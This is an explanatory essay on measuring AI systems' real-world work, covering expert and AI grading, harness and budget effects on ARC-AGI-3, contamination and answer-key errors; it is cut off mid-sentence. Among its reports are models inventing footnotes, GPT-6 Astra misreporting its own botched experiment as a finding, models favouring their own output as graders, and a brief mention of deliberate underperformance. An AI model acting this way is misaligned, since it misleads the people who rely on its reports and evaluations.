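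Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* applies the same principle to questions that nobody has answered. Epoch publishes each problem in advance, so the unsolved problems stay on the list beside the solved ones. Each problem must also have a program that can check a proposed solution, which limits the collection to problems whose solutions are easy to verify, such as finding a construction with certain properties. A success rate on the list would therefore be weak evidence of whether a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

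## Having experts grade the work

Most paid work can't be checked by a program the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. No program can decide whether a market analysis is sound or a brochure is good enough to print. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, which leaves out a lot of what people do in their jobs. Testing AI systems on the rest requires someone who knows the work to judge the results.

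### From real tasks to a verdict

Suppose the hypothetical travel company wants to know whether its agent can plan a honeymoon as well as its staff can. The company could start by drawing 100 past requests at random, because requests picked by a manager might be unusually tidy or strange.

The company also needs plans written by people for the same requests, with the same information and in a reasonable amount of time. Without this baseline, the graders would compare the agent with an ideal that the staff may not meet either.

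Before grading starts, somebody removes the names and puts all the plans in the same layout. Graders who know a plan came from a machine may mark it down because they fear for their jobs, or mark it up because they are amazed a machine did it at all. Hiding the source works only if the work itself doesn't reveal it, which is now mostly the case for pictures. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults recognise AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 71% for early Midjourney models. A grader who reads AI-written reports every day may find text easier to recognise.

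Graders can use a rubric, a list of points that the work should meet, such as "the hotels are within budget". A rubric makes every grader look at the same things, and it shows what went wrong. But it can miss faults that nobody foresaw, and simply counting the points met treats a typing error and a missed flight as equally bad.

Alternatively, the graders can compare two plans for the same couple and choose the better one. This judges the whole plan, including qualities that are hard to list. But it only shows how the agent compares with the staff, so if the staff were in a hurry, the agent could win most of the comparisons with mediocre plans.

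At least two people should grade some of the same plans independently, to check that the verdict doesn't depend on who happened to do the grading. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each accept 55 of 100 plans, they might give the same verdict on 70. Two people who accepted 55% of plans at random would agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters most when nearly everything fails, because two graders who each reject 97.5% of plans at random will agree about 95% of the time. Even a high κ doesn't prove that the graders are right, because they may share a prejudice or overlook the same mistake.

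### Code that passes its tests

Experts can also measure how much an automatic check misses. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the project's tests pass. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept changes written by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, and others broke something else or did not really fix the bug.

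The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness when calculating its figure of one half. Without the human changes, readers would have attributed every rejection to the AI.

If the same share applied to a model that scores 80% on the benchmark, its first attempt would be acceptable for only about 40% of the bugs. However, the agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, and many of the rejected changes might have needed only a small revision. The changes also came from models released in 2024 and 2025. The study is better evidence about what a pass on SWE-bench means than about how often maintainers would reject a current model's work.

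### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, starting with three tasks in February 2026. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho gave agents work that Epoch staff had already done and found none of the results good enough to use. Claude Code built a working copy of a web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the copy's predictions were far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still contained so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.

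Epoch then built a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks came from five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

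In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric points that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%. It would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it, so both models would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail scale.

Models that score 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier points. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rubric might deduct only a point or two for the wrong setting, even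 though the report would have misled anyone who relied on it.

A rubric score can rise for a long time before much of the work becomes usable. Suppose each task has 20 points and a model meets each of them independently with the same probability. At 65%, it meets all 20 on about one task in 5,500. At 95%, it does so on 36% of tasks, and at 98%, on 67%. Real rubric points are not independent, but this steep rise at high scores is one reason a model can seem useless for a job and then take it over a few versions later.

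Epoch's researchers removed one task from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If testers keep removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always look hard. In October, AI failed every task in Epoch's test even though it could do some of Epoch's work.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether AI "can do" that task depends on which of the two human standards is used.

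The two leading models are nearly tied on Epoch's combined benchmark index, so anyone relying on the index alone would have expected work of similar quality. Part of the 17-point gap in their task scores could be luck. If the models again did 11 tasks, and each model's scores typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the standard error of the gap would be about 8.5 points. Comparing the models task by task would probably reduce that error. Fable 5.2 is therefore probably better at Epoch's work, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

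All the models struggled with research tasks in November. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. METR saw a similar weakness in the judgement tasks in Kinniment and colleagues' update the same week. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of them useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the judgement tasks, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Presumably work can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use, so the ratings show progress that a count of useful designs would have missed.

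### Blind comparisons and paid projects

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers far more kinds of work than Epoch's test, with tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied their own finished version of each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the human one, without being told which was which, and said which was better or that they were about as good.

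At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 71% for GPT-5.2. Because ties count towards the score, 50% is slightly below equality with experts, though people often read it as equality. If two equally good workers tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win or tie 60% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, makes AI agents look much less capable. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 fields that include animation, architecture and game design. The graders ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5%. About 46% of the failures were below professional quality, and another 36% were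 incomplete or had faulty files. These figures are now more than a year old, and newer agents have replaced the ones tested, but a reader was still quoting them in a comment under Hong and colleagues' article in November 2026.

GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in about 39% of GDPval's comparisons, but in only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Both tests compare the model with a paid professional, so the difference is due more to the tasks than to the standard. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many of the freelance projects need video, sound or 3D models, and the projects usually take people longer than GDPval's tasks. Neither percentage is the share of jobs, or of all human work, that GPT-5 could do.

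Epoch AI criticises GDPval because models matched its experts soon after the release, yet the effects of AI on the economy stayed small. Epoch AI attributes this to benchmarks needing clean, closed tasks so that testers can run them quickly and often. This is plausible, but the economic evidence alone doesn't establish it, since how much companies use a system depends on more than how good it is.

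Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), writing for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, make nearly the opposite complaint in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that GDPval shouldn't choose its fields by their share of the economy, because the most capable models will matter most in a few valuable fields and are too expensive for many other tasks. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. It suits an investor who wants to follow the best models, but a county clerk wondering about the future of the job would learn more from GDPval.

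The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. That same month, it scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

### A fair comparison with people

GDPval's professionals worked under roughly normal conditions. Other studies put people in an artificial situation to make a comparison possible, so the results depend on what the rules allow those people to do.

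In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

These physicians were allowed to use reference materials. In an earlier version of the research, from 2025, Microsoft told physicians not to look anything up, and they averaged 20%. That was sensible, since they could have found the published cases online, but few doctors with a baffling patient would work without references, so the later figure of 36% is clearly fairer. Reference materials may not account for the whole increase, because the physicians and cases may also have differed between the two versions.

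The physicians were also generalists. A family doctor who suspects a rare disease sends the patient to a specialist, or at least asks a colleague. The 83% and 36% therefore support the claim that the system diagnoses such cases better than a generalist working alone, but not that it would beat a hospital team that includes the right specialists.

The cases are also unlike everyday practice, because the journal publishes them for being instructive and difficult. Nearly every patient has something unusual, so a system that always suspected a rare disease would look better than it should. In an ordinary clinic, most patients have common complaints, and a doctor who looked for rare causes in all of them would order many pointless tests.

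Microsoft partly answered this objection by also testing more typical emergency cases. The system was right on 80% of these and the physicians on 47%, a gap of 33 points, which is smaller than the earlier 47 but still large. The cases were still simulations, so nobody had to examine a frightened patient or notice that the patient was leaving something out. The study is strong evidence that the system can reach a diagnosis when it can get the facts by asking, and weaker evidence about the rest of a doctor's job.

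### AI models as graders

Expert time is expensive, so testers increasingly ask a language model to do the grading. They usually check the model by having it and some experts grade the same work. When OpenAI did this for GDPval, its automatic grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On that measure, the grader was nearly as good as a second expert, but OpenAI didn't treat it as a full replacement for experts.

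Such agreement on office work doesn't extend to every kind of judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of METR's November tasks. A grader can check a financial report partly by looking for the right numbers and sections, but a bad philosophical argument may have all the expected parts and still rest on one false step.

A grader can also agree well with experts overall and still be biased. Bias is worse than random error because it doesn't partly cancel out over many tasks. In Hong's November study, models preferred their own output to better human work. Suppose two systems are equally good and should each win 50 of 100 comparisons. If the grader favors the first system because it is a copy of the grader, and wrongly gives it ten of the second system's wins, the result is 60 to 40. With 10,000 comparisons the result would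 still be about 60 to 40, and the smaller error bars would make it look more certain.

Removing the names may not stop a model from favoring its own work, because it may score its own writing style higher. Testers can use a grader from a different company, or several graders, though models trained on similar text may share biases. When experts regrade a sample, testers should therefore count the grader's errors separately for each system. If the grader scores one system too high, the overall agreement rate may barely change, but the separate error rates will show it.

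This preference may also make the models worse at the work, because an agent that rates its first draft above a good human version has little reason to revise it. That would fit with the models' tendency to rely on their first attempts in Epoch's research tasks, although the study doesn't establish a causal link.

### Small samples, high costs and personal taste

Epoch's 11 expert-graded tasks are a small sample. If a model fails all 11, that shows at 95% confidence only that its success rate on similar tasks is below about 24%, and even this assumes that the 11 are a random sample of the work. But Epoch also published what went wrong, which gives readers information that a pass rate doesn't. For example, a designer can compare the crowded chart that Fable 5.1 produced with the simple one by Epoch's own designer, and judge whether that fault would matter to their own clients.

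The cost of expert grading is harder to avoid. Epoch AI estimates that GDPval took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. A laboratory can't repeat that for every new version of a model. Small tests are more practical, and Epoch published two rounds within four weeks. Epoch argues that the loss of rigour is acceptable because researchers otherwise keep measuring whatever is easy to measure.

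The most serious objection is that the verdicts are subjective. In the February test, Ho chose the tasks and graded the work knowing that it came from an AI that might take over Ho's job. Epoch's standards also include a house style that another organisation might not care about. Mantell and Stewart quote the researchers as concluding only that models can't yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch". To address this, Ho proposes that people in many other fields run the same kind of test on their own jobs.

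Personal taste is a legitimate part of the standard, since an editor's opinion decides whether an article appears. The greater danger is that graders are stricter with machines than with colleagues. Ho admits that it was a bit unfair to judge Claude's article on the first attempt, because human writers at Epoch usually get plenty of comments from others, and the October models got none. To find out how far 65% is from human performance, Epoch could mix in first drafts that its own employees also wrote without help, and have somebody grade everything blind. The employees might not score 100% either, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes.

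Graders' expectations can also change over time. Work that impressed people in 2024 may look ordinary now, which would make progress seem slower than it is. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Testers can reduce the effect of changing expectations by keeping old outputs and having the same people grade them alongside new ones, without seeing the dates.

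## How tools, settings and budgets change the result

A comparison of two models is unfair if one had better tools, more time or a better memory, even when the same people grade old and new work side by side. The effect can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, scored 13% on the public games of the ARC-AGI-3 test with its official harness. It scored 38% after OpenAI changed two settings, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it scored 95% with a harness built for games of this kind.

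### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

The nonprofit ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. The player gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that median. People can solve all the games, but most would not score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

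On the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for official scores, the best model scored 0.51% when the benchmark launched. In July, Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

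### What the adapted setup changes

The two setups differ in what they keep from earlier turns. When OpenAI examined Sol's low scores in July, it found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

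OpenAI kept the private reasoning from one action to the next and replaced the dropping of old messages with compaction, which means summarizing the history when it gets too long. With both changes, Sol thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Its score tripled, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company built for its own models. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's score and the cost of each run on the hidden games.

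| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped. It also tended to make the run cheaper, presumably because a model that has understood a game wastes fewer moves. Oddly, low reasoning effort did worse than none. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off has to think in its visible text, which the harness can keep, while at low effort some of its thinking is private and gets lost.

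With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so gaps of a point or two in that column may be due to chance.

### Which figure states the capability

The case for the Standard figure is that every company's model gets the same interface, so a high score can't come from a better memory system around the model. ARC Prize says this harness provides all the information a player needs, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of learning a new game. Outsiders can also read the notes, but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

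However, OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so, so an interface that is the same for everyone can still suit some models better than others. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepts general settings that are available to all users of a company's developer interface. He rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He says that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

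The adapted figure better shows whether an AI system could play these games well in November 2026, because the two settings are general features that contain no hints about the games, and a capability claim covers the whole system, including its memory. The 70.3% shows only how well the model plays when it has to rely on its own notes. Both figures describe games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that a perfect score amounts to general intelligence.

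Anyone ranking two models has to state the harness used for both. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, lists 97.72% for Fable and 100% for GPT-6.2. Fable's figure there is so far above 79% that it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, in which case the order reverses.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, and mentioned the changed settings in a footnote. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) rightly objects that Astra's and Sol's scores come from different tests. But the headline goes too far, because Astra beat Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness, and the adapter added another 37.

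### Other parts of the setup

A prompt helps most when it supplies information the model could not have guessed. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced that it had reworded its default prompt after a test of Claude Opus 4.8. The new prompt invites models to carry information forward and states that the harness will execute the last action mentioned. Without that warning, a model that chose one move and then discussed another could have played the wrong one. Prompts can also reveal the grader's standard. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated changes, because the goal was clean code that a project could accept. OpenAI mentions this instruction only for Astra, so it may explain part of Astra's four-point lead over Sol.

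Tools let a model hand over work that it does slowly or badly. In an experiment with a more elaborate harness, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. According to ARC Prize, a small open model from Tufa Labs won the first milestone award for this test by playing in a similar way. But each tool call adds text for the model to read and another chance of an error. If the harness can't parse the model's request for a tool, the tool doesn't run. ARC Prize leaves web search off because the model may send hidden test questions to outside websites.

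Extra attempts raise a score when the tester keeps the best one. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which their system scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the higher result. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A company makes a milder selection of this kind when it runs several reasoning settings and publishes the highest score, as OpenAI did for Astra.

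An AI system that would eventually complete a task fails if it runs out of time or tokens first. Limits also change which methods work. An agent that fills its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) loses what it has learned unless it saves it elsewhere. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, so it can still use them after older parts of the conversation are gone.

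Several agents can try different approaches and correct one another. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, Frieder's system has independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent then reviews and revises their answers. This helps if the agents make different mistakes and the reviewing agent can recognise a good answer, but the extra agents mainly add cost if they all misread the puzzle in the same way.

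### Controlled comparisons of harnesses

None of these effects is new. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The model is long out of date, but the 29-point gap is a useful benchmark for later work.

In June 2026, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses on 139 general-assistant questions. Starace published the hypotheses in advance, used five models and gave each combination of model and harness three attempts at every question. The harnesses worked as follows:

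- ReAct, a standard loop in which the model thinks, acts and looks at the result.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plans the work, carries it out and reviews it in separate roles.
- Planner-then-Executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then starts afresh to carry it out.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the three harnesses. Opus was the most sensitive to the harness of the three Claude models on these questions, although Starace had expected stronger models to be less sensitive. The planning harnesses averaged 9 and 6 tool calls per attempt, compared with 22 for ReAct, and recovered more often after a tool failed. Perhaps the reviewing step caught the errors, or the written plan was still usable after them, but the study's results don't show which.

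Two problems make the 28-point gap for Opus uncertain. A fault in the software connecting the harness to Anthropic's models caused many runs to crash. The gap is 28 points if the analysis leaves those runs out, but 14 if it counts them as wrong answers. ReAct also had different tools. It had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning harnesses shared a set of tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may be responsible for much of the difference.

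Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (August 2026) found in *DCAS* that training can make a model dependent on one harness. Most groups that publish training data for software-repair models collect it with a single harness, OpenHands. The study took open models that other groups had fine-tuned to repair software and ran them on SWE-bench Verified with four harnesses. The table gives the percentage of bugs each model fixed on the first attempt, with the models before fine-tuning for comparison.

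| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego's score was 8.4% mostly because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool requests, so most attempts contained no usable action. A tester who saw only that score would conclude that the model could hardly program.

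Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drops to fine-tuning because scores vary less, in percentage points, for the models that weren't fine-tuned. But Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning lost 72% of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, a larger share than any of the three models fine-tuned from it lost, so some of the weakness was there before fine-tuning. The study may also exaggerate the drops, because it took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from earlier reports instead of running those tests itself.

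The mini-swe-agent harness consists of about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that its published results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger. Those results come from different models and dates, so they show that a model can score highly with a minimal harness, but not that larger harnesses add nothing. For the small open models in the table, mini-swe-agent was usually the worst choice. The paper also cites an experiment in which software improved a similarly simple harness. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and the code connecting the parts, while changing the main prompt alone did not help.

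Changing the harness may affect systems' rankings less than their scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which the order of the systems stayed stable while predictions of their exact scores got worse. The results for Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the order may not be stable for two models close to the top.

### Tuning the setup without tuning to the test

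Suppose the hypothetical travel company has 150 past requests and wants to know how well its agent could do. It should set 100 aside and use the other 50 to try out prompts, tools and settings. Engineers read the failed attempts on those 50 and repair faults unrelated to booking trips, such as a browser that times out or a tool request in the wrong format. They then stop changing the setup and run it on the 100 unseen requests.

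If they tuned the prompt on all 150 requests, luck would inflate the result. Suppose ten prompts each have a true success rate of 80%. On 100 requests, each prompt's score typically varies by 4 points, and if the variations are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. Testing that prompt on fresh requests would give 80% on average.

The company should decide before the final run how to handle crashes. Starace's software retried attempts that ended in a technical error but never those that ended in a wrong answer, because retrying wrong answers would have given some systems extra chances. The company should apply the same rule to every model it compares.

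Hidden tasks help detect a harness that fits the test too closely. Zeng and colleagues reported their 95% on public games, which any developer can study. Before ARC Prize verifies an outside system on ARC-AGI-3, it checks that scores on the public and hidden games differ by no more than 15 points.

Unequal effort can also distort a comparison. According to Starace, Kwa and colleagues at METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others. They sensibly treat their time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, but the models that got less tuning may look further behind than they are. Even with careful tuning, the results understate a model's ability if it underperforms on purpose.

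Comparisons with people also depend on which tools each side has. ARC Prize gives human players the same actions as the models, presented as buttons, and the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It therefore reports Astra's results with self-written programs as those of a model with tools, separately from the comparison with humans. An evaluator who wants to include such tools in the comparison could let the people use a computer too.

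### Three policies for a fair test

Testers can defend at least three policies, depending on what they want to learn. One is to give every model the same standard harness, which lets testers compare the models directly. This suits a researcher who wants to follow progress over time, provided that the harness doesn't disable something that one company's models depend on. OpenAI followed this policy when it compared how safely models use a computer, and called it the fair comparison, although it preferred its own settings for ARC-AGI-3.

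Making the best effort for each model shows what people could achieve with it. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know this, since an attacker will not stick to the default settings. The result depends on the testers' skill and patience, and it goes out of date when somebody finds a better harness.

Testing the product as sold shows what a customer will get. This is the right way to test a chatbot that voters use or an office assistant, but the company may change the product the following week. OpenAI notes that its published scores come from its research environment or its developer interface, which can give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

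The test setup can greatly change the measured difference between two models. In OpenAI's computer-use safety test, where lower scores are better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22% on a generic harness. With an automatic reviewer that OpenAI's products include by default, they scored 1.8% and 4.3%. These results show that the newer model is much safer by itself, but that a customer with the reviewer switched on would notice less of an improvement.

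ARC Prize's Provider Adapter falls between a best-effort setup and the product as sold. It uses the memory features of real products but leaves out the code tools that many customers have.

### How a cost limit can reverse the verdict

ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run on the hidden games to $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than that. All twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize published the results anyway, but a strict reading of its rules would have excluded the first near-perfect score.

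The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 for each of the 55 hidden games. If a tester had stopped it at $10,000 and marked the remaining games as failures, the run would have covered about 29 games and scored roughly 53%, assuming that the games cost similar amounts. Under the same rule, the best run on the Standard harness would have dropped from 62.7% to about 24%. A separate limit for each game, which ARC Prize said it would introduce after Opus 4.8 exceeded the budget, could lower scores further. Dividing $10,000 equally allows $182 per game, and Astra would reach that limit before finishing a typical game. The same model would then fail most of the games instead of solving almost all of them.

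People were also much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. So in September 2026, an AI system could play these games in as few actions as people, but not as cheaply.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per correct answer. In Starace's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ReAct cost $0.44 per correct answer on the easier questions, while Opus 4.7 cost $0.24. Sonnet's tokens are cheaper, but it used more of them and got fewer answers right. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Planner-then-Executor was both the cheapest combination and the most accurate. It got 86% right at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater.

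Some budgets exclude the strongest models. ARC Prize's 2026 competition required systems to run without internet access on limited hardware, which ruled out models available only through a company's servers. Frieder's system ran an open Qwen model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The official scores, including GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, come from different games and are not directly comparable. But in ARC Prize's general results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had only 5.81% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open had 0.42%. Less than two months later, the competition results showed that a well-prepared open model could play these games at a tiny fraction of what Astra's runs had cost, although a reader of the general results might reasonably have concluded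 that open models could not play them.

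## When a score is false

A test can give every model the same tools and budget and still record the wrong result. It can credit a system with an ability it didn't show (a false success) or reject good work (a false failure). Both happened on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python bugs, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to stop to leaked solutions and faulty tests.

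### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would answer new questions. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its bugs and fixes come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data.

OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so in the strongest cases another model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models could recall details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair exactly when given only the task's ID.

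A leak needn't include the test itself. One task required a parameter that its description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter, and then added it.

OpenAI gives examples but no count of the tasks each model remembered, so the evidence shows that leaks happened but not how many points they added. Testers can estimate the gain by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The paper also recommends putting a canary string in the files. This is a unique piece of text that developers can search for when they filter their training data. It helps only if developers search for it and people who copy the questions copy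 the string too.

### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, had far more errors than its makers first thought. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Perhaps the first reviewers missed so many errors because someone who has seen the answer is less likely to find a mistake than someone who solves the problem independently.

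Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all the models' scores rose after the corrections, while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The faulty problems had therefore made the models look less capable than they were, but had less effect on which model looked best.

The usual way to find errors in an answer key is to recheck questions on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key. This finds correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses questions where the models make the same mistake as the key, because those answers are marked correct.

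### What 92% means when 8% of the keys are wrong

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong for eight of them. This is a realistic share, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of that benchmark's tasks contain errors. Three invented systems all score 92%:

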